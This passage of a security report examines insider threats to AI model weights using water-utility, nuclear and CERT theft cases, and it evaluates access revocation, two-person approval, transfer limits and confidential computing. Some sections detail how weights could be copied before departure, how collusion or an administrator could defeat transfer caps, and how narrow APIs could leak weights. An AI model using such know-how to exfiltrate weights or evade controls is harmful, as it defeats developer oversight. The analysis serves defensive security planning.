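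### Better precedents for theft

Thefts of nuclear material resemble the theft of model weights more closely than the water cases do. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, the material disappeared without anyone noticing, so Bunn and Sagan suspect insiders there too. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years.

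Like model weights, nuclear material can be valuable to a foreign state, and staff must handle it to do their jobs. In both cases, preventing theft matters more than responding to it. Bunn and Sagan consider it easier to limit the damage from sabotage at a nuclear site than from theft, because stolen material could be anywhere once it has left. The main difference is that weight theft is harder to detect, because a careful inventory can find that uranium is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

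All the known water insiders seem to have acted alone, but the nuclear record also includes conspiracies. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, and at least two insiders worked together in about 19% of the thefts in CERT's data. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts covering most countries that hold weapons-usable nuclear material, none of the experts rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat. A developer that relied only on the water cases might also underestimate this threat.

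Nuclear cases cannot provide a rate either, because Bunn and Sagan chose theirs for the lessons they offer. They point out that nuclear operators routinely share accident reports but have no comparable system for security incidents, and they propose one. AI developers could likewise share a confidential register of insider incidents, including the number of staff with access at each company, which would be a far better basis for a forecast than the water record.

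CERT's later work is more specific about timing. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) examined how far back a company should check the activity of someone who is leaving. Of 93 thefts in CERT's database, 26 had precise dates, happened before the person left and were discovered afterwards. For each, the researchers counted the days between the last known theft and the person's departure.

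They then fitted a curve to the results. On this curve, the chance that the last theft fell on a particular day shrinks by about 2% for each day further back from the departure. The share of last thefts that fall within the final *n* days is

1 − (1 − 0.02049)ⁿ

This gives about 71% for 60 days, close to the 70% the researchers obtained by simulation, and about a third for three weeks. A company that checked the last two months of activity would therefore have a chance of catching most of these thieves before they left.

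The estimate is rough because the sample is small and, as the researchers acknowledge, even the best-fitting curve differed significantly from the data. They also studied only people who had left, so the figures do not show that departing staff are more likely to steal than those who stay. A check of Ding's last two months would have missed his main uploads, which ended in May 2023, but it would have covered some other Google files that, according to the indictment, he uploaded that December, a few weeks before he resigned. The allegations against Li and against OpenAI's former employee also fit the pattern, since both concern files taken shortly before a move.

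Three of the four convicted water insiders attacked after resigning, so cancelling their access on their last day might have stopped at least some of them. It would have come too late for most of the thieves in CERT's cases, who took the files while they still worked for the company.

### What survives of each premise

Insiders at water utilities have repeatedly misused their access, but nobody knows how often, so these cases cannot support a forecast for AI developers. The conditions at the utilities explain how these insiders got in, but not which utilities were likely to have such cases or which employees were likely to cause them.

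The conditions in the water cases apply only partly to AI developers. Developers have staff who could do serious harm alone, and their size and turnover create many chances to leave an account open, but they are less likely than a rural utility to let everyone share one password for years. Tampering with a model is fairly similar to what the water insiders did. Weight theft is much less so, and nuclear cases and CERT's research on departing staff are better guides to it.

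The water cases do support a more modest prediction. If a developer leaves a former engineer's access open, or lets one person change a model unobserved, anyone who decides to misuse that access will probably succeed at first, as all four convicted water insiders did. The cases are not a reliable basis for estimating how many people will try.

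## Ending access and identifying who used it

Wyatt Travnichek shut down the Kansas plant with two passwords that his former employer could have changed about two months earlier. Changing a password takes almost no effort, and *Water & Wastewater Sector* (2025), a quarterly security bulletin from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and WaterISAC, begins its seven recommendations to utilities with measures of this kind. They are access controls and a second login factor (proof of identity beyond the password, such as a code on a phone). AI developers can copy most of these measures, but their engineers have many more ways into the company's systems than a water operator has. The measures also do little to stop someone from taking files before leaving.

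### What the 2021 advisory recommends

The 2021 joint advisory from CISA and three other agencies tells utilities to deactivate and remove accounts within a fixed period after people leave or an account falls out of use, and lets each utility choose the number of days. It also recommends removing or renaming the default accounts that come with equipment, and watching for suppliers who create administrator accounts.

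The agencies recommend requiring a second authentication factor for every remote connection to the plant network. They also recommend that utilities allow only people with a verified need to connect, keep logs and review them regularly, and search their networks for remote-access programs. They suggest that staff start such a program manually when they need it and stop it afterwards.

Some of this advice would not have worked well at the Post Rock district in Kansas. Its staff used remote access to watch the plant from home after hours, when there may have been nobody on site to start the program. A rule about inactive accounts would not have caught the old login, because Travnichek's former colleagues were still using it. The agencies tell staff to watch for logins by former employees and logins at unusual hours, but staff can't tell who is logging in to a shared account, and evening logins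 were routine at Post Rock.

The advisory says that the former employee used "his user credentials", whereas Idaho National Laboratory describes a shared login. The laboratory's account is better supported because, according to KSHB, prosecutors also referred to a shared passcode. Ending access through a shared login takes more work than closing a personal account, because everyone else has to be given the new password, and a busy manager can easily put that off.

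### How common shared and leftover logins are

There seems to be no published count of utilities that share logins or leave former employees' access open. The best-known figure on utilities' failings comes from EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024), which reported that over 70% of the water systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. That section requires larger systems to assess their risks and write emergency plans. A utility can violate it by leaving a required part out of a plan, so the figure does not measure how common login problems are. EPA separately reported that some systems had a single login for all staff or had failed to cut off former employees, but did not say how many.

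The figures in newer reports do not separate leftover or shared logins from other weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing written after reported attacks on water systems in at least seven states, still relies on the 70% figure. It also cites a 2024 assessment by the EPA's inspector general, which found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 (about 9%) of 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. Water Online's *EPA Actions Help Safeguard Water Systems From Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the EPA identified weaknesses at 277 systems in 2025, and that the remedies included stricter access controls.

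Inspections are also infrequent. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, 179 of the agency's checks in fiscal year 2025 covered section 1433. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year, and section 1433 exempts the 81% that serve 3,300 people or fewer. That leaves about 9,400, so at the 2025 pace the EPA would need more than 50 years to check each one once.

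The inspections found these problems at utilities other than Post Rock, but they don't show how common the problems are.

### Which attacks these controls would have stopped

| Control | Kansas | Discovery Bay | Maroochy | Stoughton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling or changing logins when someone leaves | Yes | Only if it covered the remote-access program | No | No |
| Individual accounts | Only if the utility also closed his | Probably not | No | No |
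| Second login factor | Only if his phone or device no longer worked for it | Probably not, since he had set up the connection | No | No |
| Searching for remote-access programs | No, since the program was an approved one | Probably | No | No |

In Kansas, changing either of the two passwords would probably have stopped Travnichek. A second factor might not have stopped him, because several people used the account. The service might have accepted codes from several phones, and someone would have had to remember to remove his. With individual accounts, a manager would still have had to close his, but could have done so without disturbing anyone else. Any later attempt to use it would have been a warning.

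To end Gallo's access at Discovery Bay, the employer needed to find a remote-access program as well as close an account. According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Rambler Gallo* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), the plant's private network had no direct connection to the internet, but a laptop at the plant could reach the network. Gallo installed TeamViewer on that laptop and on his own computer. Searching the laptop when he resigned would probably have revealed the program.

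Closing unneeded network ports, which the 2021 advisory also recommends, might not have stopped either man. Idaho National Laboratory explains that GoToMyPC, the service used in Kansas, relies on outbound connections from the plant's computer, and TeamViewer can work in a similar way. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop such programs. The utility has to block the programs themselves or allow only approved connections.

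In these two cases, ending access at all mattered more than ending it quickly. The indictment dates Gallo's resignation to 9 December 2020 and the start of the attack to about 15 January 2021, 37 days later. Travnichek waited at least 55 days. A thorough monthly check of logins and remote-access programs would have taken place before either attack.

The unexplained Bay Area login happened on 15 January, the same date the indictment gives, so the two accounts probably describe one event. Vaguer dates in a news report had suggested two. If they are the same event, the generous count of American insider cases falls from five to four.

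None of the controls in the table would have stopped Vitek Boden at Maroochy, because he sent commands by radio and needed no login. The contractor he had worked for would have had to recover its equipment. The 2021 advisory also recommends encrypting wireless traffic and making devices prove their identity. Those measures could have helped at Maroochy if the contractor had also cancelled the identity of the station computer Boden kept. In Stoughton, Robert Bullock still worked for the town, so controls triggered by an employee's departure would not have applied. An individual key card would have let him into the pumping station, but it could have recorded his entry.

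### Deadlines for power-grid operators

Water utilities mostly choose their own deadlines for ending access. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, described efforts to improve the sector's cybersecurity as voluntary. In March 2023 the EPA tried to make states check the security of water control systems during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement that October after a legal challenge (Congressional Research Service).

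Power-grid operators in the United States have binding deadlines for removing staff access. The deadlines are in *CIP-004-7*, a personnel and training standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets rules for the grid under federal oversight. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.1*, an operator must start removing a person's remote access and unescorted physical access when it takes action to end their employment, and finish within 24 hours. It can delete the person's accounts later, as long as they can no longer get in.

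The standard also applies when someone changes jobs within the company. Under myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.2*, the operator has until the end of the next calendar day to revoke access that the person no longer needs. Under myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 6.3*, the same deadline applies to a leaver's access to protected information about grid systems.

These deadlines still apply, although NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists CIP-004-7 among the versions NERC wants to replace. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved 11 revised standards in March 2026 in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They do not take effect until 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

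A 24-hour limit would have been ample in Kansas and at Discovery Bay, but it is too long for model weights. Someone with an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could copy a two-terabyte model five times in 24 hours. A developer should end a person's access to weights no later than the moment they leave or, if it is dismissing them, before telling them.

Under the rule on job changes, the time limit for removing access starts only when the employer decides that the person no longer needs it, so if no manager makes that decision, the access can continue indefinitely. A researcher who moves between projects every few months could collect permissions for years. An AI developer could avoid this by making project permissions expire automatically unless the new manager renews them.

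### Closing an AI engineer's access

Many large companies use single sign-on, in which one account opens email, code, storage and most other tools. Disabling that account blocks new logins to all of them, a big advantage over a utility with a separate password for each system. But after someone logs in, an application usually issues a token, a temporary digital pass that lets them keep working without re-entering the password. Some applications accept a token for hours or days without checking whether the account is still active. The developer therefore has to end open sessions as well as disable the account.

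Cloud keys can bypass single sign-on. A cloud key is a long string of characters that a program presents to a storage service instead of a username and password. An engineer might create one so that a script can fetch files overnight, then leave copies in a settings file and on a laptop. The script can't enter a code from a phone, so two-factor authentication usually doesn't protect the key.

Service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, can create the same problem as Post Rock's shared password. Suppose six engineers know the key to a service account that a training job uses to read weights. When one of them leaves, the developer has to issue a new key and update every program that uses the old one. If it misses a program, a training run may crash, which gives the remaining engineers a reason to postpone the change.

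Disabling a person's login may not end their running jobs or open terminal sessions on a computing cluster, and a job they scheduled could copy files a week after they leave. Someone has to stop these jobs or transfer them to a colleague.

A company can collect a laptop it owns and remotely erase one it manages, but it usually can't do either with an engineer's home computer. Recovering the contractor's station computer at Maroochy would have taken a tool away from Boden, but an engineer can return a laptop and keep a copy of everything on it.

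Partner companies may be the hardest part to manage. In *Enforcement Explained*, Hattery, a lawyer at ReliabilityFirst, which enforces grid standards, describes many cases in which grid operators missed the 24-hour deadline because a supplier did not report that one of its workers had left. Some operators learned of a dismissal only months later, sometimes even though the contract required prompt notice. These workers are the same kind of insider as Boden and Gallo.

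Hattery suggests asking suppliers for an updated staff list every day and checking each week for people who have stopped using their access. An AI developer could ask the same of cloud companies whose technicians reach its servers, and of outside testers who work with unreleased models. Hattery also suggests asking whether the supplier's staff need unescorted access at all. Withholding unescorted access is more reliable than a contract clause because it works even if the developer doesn't learn that someone has left.

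AI agents add another set of credentials. An engineer may give an agent a token that lets it read code, start jobs or fetch files, and an agent on the company's servers can keep running after the engineer leaves. The agent may also have created new keys during a task. Each agent should have a named human owner, and its tokens should stop working when the owner leaves unless a colleague formally takes over. If the agent uses the engineer's own login, the log cannot show whether the engineer or the agent opened a file.

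Administrators deserve the most careful check because they can create accounts for themselves. Outside the water industry, a medical centre dismissed its IT administrator, Levii Delgado, who later pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Delaware, he was sentenced to six months of home confinement, the same as Gallo.

The practice of giving each person their own account applies fully to AI developers, provided that programs and agents have their own accounts too. A login still shows only which account was used, not necessarily who used it, as the allegation about Linwei Ding's badge illustrates. Prompt revocation of access also applies fully, but AI developers have to revoke access in more places and faster than a water plant does. Keys that expire after a few hours would help, because the developer would not have to find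 every key on an employee's last day.

Requiring a second login factor carries over only partly to protecting model weights. It can keep a stranger out of an engineer's account, but an engineer who intends to steal weights already has the phone or security key. Searching for hidden remote access also carries over only partly. The Discovery Bay indictment describes one laptop that needed checking, while an AI developer may have thousands of machines and has to look for keys and scheduled jobs as well as programs. Recording each key, job and program when someone creates it is easier than finding them all later.

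### A departure, day by day

A hypothetical engineer who can read the weights of a two-terabyte model gives two weeks' notice. The engineer's employer requires individual accounts and a second authentication factor, and has a perfect procedure for ending access when staff leave, but it doesn't limit copying.

| Day | What the engineer does | What the access controls do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Accepts a rival's offer and tells nobody | Nothing, since the employer doesn't know |
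| 3, Wednesday | Copies design documents to a personal account | Accept the login and record the engineer's name |
| 9, Tuesday | Copies the weights to a portable drive | Accept the login again; the copy takes about four and a half hours |
| 15, Monday | Gives notice | The developer can now remove access to weights and review recent activity |
| 16 to 25 | Hands over work to colleagues | Prevent further copying only if the developer acted on day 15 |
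| 26, Friday | Leaves at 5 p.m. | Close the main account, end sessions and jobs, and cancel keys and agent tokens |
| 27, Saturday | No longer works there | The grid's 24-hour deadline passes at 5 p.m.; any key still working is leftover access |
| 29, Monday | Starts at the rival with the drive | Nothing, since the copies are outside the company |

Closing all access on day 26 meets the grid deadline with a day to spare and prevents a repeat of the Kansas case, but it cannot retrieve the documents copied on day 3 or the weights copied on day 9. The individual account leaves a record of who copied them. That record could help a prosecutor, or help the developer recover the drive if someone checks the log before the engineer leaves.

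Restricting access on day 15 would stop some thefts. Moore, McIntire and colleagues fitted a curve to the timing of thefts by departing staff. On that curve, about 22% of thieves made their last known theft in their final 12 days, which in this example is the period between notice and departure. Another 20% made theirs in the two weeks before that, when this engineer had accepted an offer but told nobody. The other 58% made theirs earlier.

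So removing access when employees gave notice might have interrupted about a fifth of those thieves, and some of them had probably taken other files by then. None of the thefts behind this rough estimate is known to have involved model weights. Such a rule would not have stopped Ding, who took his files before resigning.

### What earlier restriction would cost

Removing access as soon as someone's notice period begins loses fairly little working time. Suppose 300 engineers can read a developer's weights and 30 of them leave each year, each with ten working days of notice. If those 30 could do nothing useful without access, the developer would lose 300 working days a year, about 0.4% of the group's working time. The real loss would probably be smaller, because they could still write instructions and answer colleagues' questions.

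An engineer who knows that giving notice ends access may wait until the last possible day to give it, which leaves less time for a handover. A thief who knows this will copy the files before giving notice, so the share of thefts the rule interrupts may fall below a fifth. Even so, a developer with valuable weights should probably adopt the rule, because its drawbacks are small and some thefts are impulsive or badly planned.

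Restricting access before engineers give notice is much more disruptive. The developer does not know which 30 of the 300 engineers will leave, and an engineer who has accepted another job has little reason to say so early. To prevent the copying on day 9, the developer would have to restrict all 300 throughout the year, including the 270 who are staying.

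## Limiting what one authorised person can do

A developer cannot tell which of its engineers have secretly accepted another job, but it can limit what any of them could take. Some controls work even when an authorised person is using their own login. Water plants have long relied on such controls, since the size and design of a pump or valve limit what an operator can make it do.

### Physical limits at a water plant

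Suppose a plant sends out 100,000 litres of water an hour and aims for 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. It needs 150 grams of chlorine an hour. If its chlorine solution contains 100 grams per litre, the pump has to deliver 1.5 litres an hour. A pump that can deliver only 3 litres an hour limits the dose to 3 milligrams per litre, which is under the US limit of 4. A pump that can deliver 60 litres an hour could raise the dose to 60 milligrams per litre, whether an operator typed the wrong number or meant to do harm.

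The same pump is less safe at night. If the flow falls to 25,000 litres an hour, 3 litres of solution would give a dose of 12 milligrams per litre. A pump small enough for that flow would be too weak during the day, so the plant needs two pumps, or a switch that cuts the power when the flow drops. CISA recommends physical limits partly because they let staff start from the worst case and work out how to prevent it. It considers them especially useful to small utilities with limited cybersecurity.

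The other devices on CISA's list work in similar ways. Gearing can make a valve turn slowly, so that nobody can slam it shut and cause a pressure surge in the pipes. A pressure switch can cut a pump's power when the pressure passes a set point, without waiting for the control software. Someone has to go to the plant with tools to change these limits. The devices don't check who gave a command, so the limits apply equally to a stranger with a stolen password and to the plant's most senior operator.

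However, none of the four convicted insiders tried to raise a dose. They stopped pumps, shut down a plant or removed software, and fitting smaller pumps doesn't prevent any of these. A utility can also guard against too little chlorine, for example with a device that closes the outlet when a sensor detects a level that is too low. In Stoughton, that might have kept the badly disinfected water out of the pipes. It would also have let Robert Bullock interrupt the supply from that station, but a short interruption is safer than supplying badly disinfected water.

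### The alarm in Stoughton

Two safeguards are independent if defeating one leaves the other working. The pump and the alarm in Stoughton may not have been independent. The claim that Bullock disabled the alarm remains unproven, but according to CBS News' *Man pleads guilty to tampering with drinking water supply in Massachusetts town*, the town manager told residents that there was no sign of forced entry and that only someone who knew both systems could have adjusted them this way.

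Staff found the pump off the next day, according to the Miami Herald's *Worker tampers with MA town's drinking supply by unleashing untreated water*. If the town manager was right about the alarm, one person could both stop the chlorine and silence the alarm that should have reported it, so the alarm would have protected the town against a broken pump but not against a member of staff.

MassDEP, the state's environmental agency, tells water suppliers to test controls and alarms quarterly. A quarterly test can find an alarm that failed last month, but not one that somebody disabled an hour ago. A better safeguard would be a second chlorine sensor further along the pipe that alerts people outside the water department and that the station's staff cannot switch off. It should also send a regular signal, so that losing the signal serves as a warning. CISA does not discuss such alarms, but they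 follow from its advice to make safety systems independent of the control system.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

An AI developer can start by keeping its weights in fewer places, because an extra copy on a poorly protected server can undo all the protection around the main one. At RAND's SL2, the developer would keep weights on servers and off laptops, and either block stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, employees could no longer make copies for themselves. Each new full copy, for a new data centre for example, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

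The developer can then reduce the number of people who can read the files. If each reader has a probability *p* of misusing that access in a year, and readers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who can read the model weights had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing them in a given year, a made-up figure, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be 9.5% with 1,000 readers and 0.5% with 50. If the chance per person were ten times higher, the figures would be 63% and 4.9%. Nobody knows the real probability, but cutting the number of readers lowers the risk in both cases.

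RAND suggests a separate cap for each kind of access at SL3. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Even if these groups did not overlap, the 170 people would give a yearly chance of 1.7% under the first assumption. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

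The formula probably overstates the benefit of reducing the number of people who can read the weights. A government that wants a model will try to recruit one of the remaining readers, so the risk per person may rise as the group shrinks. The count also has to include administrators who could give themselves access, so a developer with 50 official readers and 30 such administrators should count 80 people.

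### Using a model without reading its files

Cutting the number of people who can read the weights is easier if staff can do their work without reading them. Fine-tuning needs more than the ordinary text interface, and RAND describes a way to support it through two narrow functions while the weights stay on the server. The first function takes an input in numerical form and returns the results from the model's final layer. The researcher works out how those results should change and sends the corrections to the second function, which passes them back through the model.

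Such functions are easy to get wrong. Even if a function returns only one weight per request, a program could call it a trillion times and rebuild the model. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own formula for scoring the model's answers, because they could choose one whose scores reveal the weights. Someone with security expertise therefore has to consider what a function could disclose over many calls, as well as whether it copies files.

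Software for debugging models or studying their internal workings often reads all the weights, and RAND acknowledges that many existing tools would fail its test. It offers two alternatives for research that needs more freedom. Researchers could run any code on a server that releases very little data, or work without output limits in a guarded room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. The room allows the most flexible research but is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

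Anthropic set out a similar plan in October 2024 to give researchers tools that do not need direct access to weights. A well-designed tool of this kind is the nearest equivalent to a control screen that lets an operator adjust chlorine only within a safe range.

People can still misuse a model through interfaces that prevent them from copying it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic confirmed in 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, and this means of access stayed open for several weeks. Nobody is reported to have taken weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by cutting off access.

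### Two-person approval

Some people still have to copy weights or change the software that protects them. Under two-person approval, an engineer submits a request with a reason, and the system carries it out only if a second authorised person reviews and approves it. The second person should see exactly what the system will do, since a request to "update the backup script" could hide a command to send files elsewhere.

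RAND would require at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3, and stresses that no emergency option or alternative route should let anyone skip this step. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code staff use to access the weights. The delay gives colleagues time to object and prevents an intruder who controls two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

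Two-person approval suits access to model weights better than the daily running of a water plant. A small utility could not easily adopt it, because when only one operator is on call at night, requiring a second person to approve every pump command could delay an urgent repair. An AI developer with thousands of staff can keep an approver available at all hours, and copying a model is seldom urgent.

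### Outbound transfer limits

An outbound transfer limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. The table shows how long a trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes (TB) would take to leave under different limits.

| Limit | Full model (2 TB) | A quarter of the size | A tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
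| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 gigabytes per year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 571 years | 143 years | 57 years |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Models still work fairly well with four bits per parameter instead of 16, which cuts the size to a quarter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given word, so part of the model may be worth stealing on its own. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. On that assumption, a limit of 1 megabyte per second gives a developer little more than a weekend to notice the theft.

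The two strictest limits are examples from RAND. It suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour for a server on which researchers run their own code. At SL4, it suggests capping everything that leaves a protected site at a share of the model's size, such as 5% a year, which is 100 gigabytes for this model. RAND says more research is needed to set the right share.

The 5% cap would be hard to apply to a model that serves the public. A hundred gigabytes a year is about 3,200 bytes per second, or roughly 800 tokens of plain text per second. That is enough for 16 conversations at once, at 50 tokens per second each. A popular service needs far more, and a cap high enough to allow it would also let a thief take the weights faster. The developer would have to combine a looser cap with equipment that releases only ordinary answers. For this purpose, RAND recommends at SL4 simple, specialised hardware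 that could not run other programs.

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about transfer limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be right about different systems, since a research server can operate with much less output than a public chatbot.

A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying weights to a portable drive. The hypothetical engineer who copied the weights on day 9 needed only a working port and a drive small enough to carry out in a pocket. At SL4, RAND recommends that developers remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy glue, and ban phones, laptops and drives near the machines that hold weights.

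### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage, but they normally have to be decrypted before the model can run, and a server administrator may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware. In the arrangement RAND describes, the protected area creates the encryption key and never releases it. The hardware runs only code that reviewers have checked and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only its answer.

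A cloud company's technician who copied the storage drive or took control of the server's ordinary software would then get only encrypted data. The dispute over whether cloud staff count as insiders would matter less.

In mid-2024 RAND found that its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. It also judged that the technology was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips and that the versions then available did not protect against physical attacks. That judgement is more than two years old and may not describe current chips.

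Confidential computing also requires trusting whoever signs the approved code. That person could sign a version that sends out the weights, so signing needs two-person approval.

### Where independence fails

Developers may overestimate how much protection a second person adds. Suppose again that each of 50 readers has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of being willing to steal a model. If they decided independently, the chance that any two were willing in the same year would be about 1 in 80,000. But conspirators recruit each other, and in CERT's data on insider theft, at least two insiders worked together in about 19% of cases. Applying that share to the 0.5% yearly chance that at least one reader is willing gives roughly 1 in 1,000, which is about 80 times higher. Both figures are rough, but they show why a developer should not treat the two decisions as independent.

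Collusion can also defeat individual transfer limits. In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One researcher would need almost 42 years to remove a compressed model of 500 gigabytes, but 50 together would need ten months. A thief who took over many accounts would not need willing partners. The developer therefore needs to cap the total transferred across all accounts as well as the amount each person can transfer, which RAND also recommends.

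The second person may also be honest but inattentive. An approver who sees 30 legitimate requests a day soon learns to expect that the next one will be legitimate too. If that approver would notice only one bad request in 20, adding a second, similar approver raises the chance of catching a bad request from 5% to just under 10%. It would take 32 such approvers to do as well as one who catches 80%. A developer would gain more by reducing the number of requests, so that approvers have time to read each one, than by adding approvers.

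Administrators are the hardest staff to restrict, because they maintain the controls that apply to them. An administrator might raise a transfer limit, add a name to the list of people who can read the weights, or switch off the approval tool. At xAI, an employee got around the review process for Grok's instructions, which shows that a written rule is not enough if someone can reach the system by another route.

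At SL4, RAND suggests enforcing transfer limits with cables that can carry only so much data. Such a cable is the closest equivalent to an undersized chlorine pump, because an administrator cannot raise its capacity through software. Someone would have to enter the data centre and replace it, and RAND suggests using guards and electronic systems to prevent one or two people from entering without further approval.

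RAND also asks developers to maintain two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed, and testers should treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. A developer with a list of readers, an approval tool and a transfer limit has only one independent layer if the same administrator account can change all three.

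### What developers say they have in place

In May 2025 Anthropic said it protected its weights with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a rule that employees' computers may run only approved software. It also announced "preliminary" limits on outbound data. Without knowing the permitted rate, outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic did not promise that the controls would stop insiders who can reach the systems that process weights. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and refer to RAND's SL4, which Zvi noted with approval.

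OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. The statement is too old to establish where the weights are now, and it did not include the number of employees who could read them. Meta committed at around the same time to restricting access to its unreleased weights to people "whose job function requires" it. Such a rule does not cap the number of people with access, since a company can create any number of jobs that require it.

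The best-tested evidence about Google comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, which concerned documents rather than model weights. None of this shows whether OpenAI's or Google's current controls are stronger or weaker than Anthropic's.

For SL3, RAND recommends that developers hire outside experts, give them employee credentials and the system's code, and let them try to get past the controls. There seems to be no published test in which outsiders with staff access tried to remove a leading developer's weights. The reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 were not such a test, at least by Anthropic's account.

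Anthropic has expanded outside review of its risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers. Such a review can expose risks missing from a report, though it is not a test of a transfer limit. Anthropic has had to correct its first risk report, from February 2026, because the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low, according to The Next Web. An outside tip revealed that contractors had misused an API key on the same platforms.

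### Ideas small enough to remember

Transfer limits protect weights because weights are large, but many of the techniques behind a model are small enough to get past them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design most large language models use.

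Under a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour on outgoing data, sending out a full two-terabyte model would take 571 years. A 200-word description of a training technique is about 1,200 bytes and could be sent out in 11 seconds, and an employee who remembers the technique would not need the network. Even a complicated training system with 50,000 lines of code might take up only 2 megabytes, which could be sent out in five hours.

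The theft of a technique can be serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, but a stolen technique may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The technique is much less useful without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal group might prefer the weights, while a rival developer or a government with its own AI programme might gain more from the technique.

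To protect ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part they need. At their second level of protection, teams avoid sharing sensitive research more widely than necessary. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what. The fourth uses encryption to separate groups' files, so that even an administrator in one group cannot read another group's files. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

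These restrictions limit how much one person can reveal, much as a small pump limits how much chlorine one operator can add. They also disrupt work more than controls on weights do. Engineers can use a model without reading its weights, but researchers have to understand a technique to improve it, and they often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The 20 experts in the study disagreed strongly about whether the security would justify the disruption.

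## Screening and monitoring staff, and recovering after misuse

No matter how few people can access a developer's model weights, one of them could still do serious harm, so the developer has to notice misuse soon enough to respond. The Kansas attack left many traces before the plant stopped, but they probably would not have alarmed anyone who saw them.

### Visible but not suspicious

Idaho National Laboratory analyzed the Kansas attack to work out what the water district could have noticed. It matched Wyatt Travnichek's actions to six techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, then listed the signs each technique would leave. Of the 58 signs, 56 came before the shutdown. The laboratory rated 48 of those as highly perceivable, mostly because access logs would probably have recorded them.

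It also concluded that the login would probably not have looked malicious, because several authorised people shared the account and the utility routinely used the remote-access program. Both findings can be true, since a sign can be easy to see without being suspicious. When Travnichek's phone connected, the program looked up certain web addresses, opened network connections and wrote log entries, much as it would have if an operator had been checking the plant from home.

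The total of 58 also overstates the evidence, because the laboratory listed signs separately for each technique and several techniques describe the same login. Eleven web-address lookups appear three times each and account for 33 of the 56 early signs. Without the duplicates, about 18 remain, and nearly all show only that somebody was using the program. One is "anomalous" use of the shared account, which staff could recognize as anomalous only if they already knew that the user had left.

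A sign is evidence of misuse only if it is more common during misuse than during ordinary work. Only the last two signs on the list, the stopped filtration and the loss of the plant's systems, clearly met this test. Even if someone had recognised an earlier sign, they would have had little time to act, because the laboratory places the 48 perceivable signs in the minutes before the shutdown. The laboratory also could not confirm that the utility was keeping the necessary logs.

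The utility could have made each login more informative by checking it against what the on-call operator knew. For example, the system could have texted the operator whenever anyone connected. An operator who had not connected would then have known at once that someone else had, even with a shared account, provided that the operator read the text.

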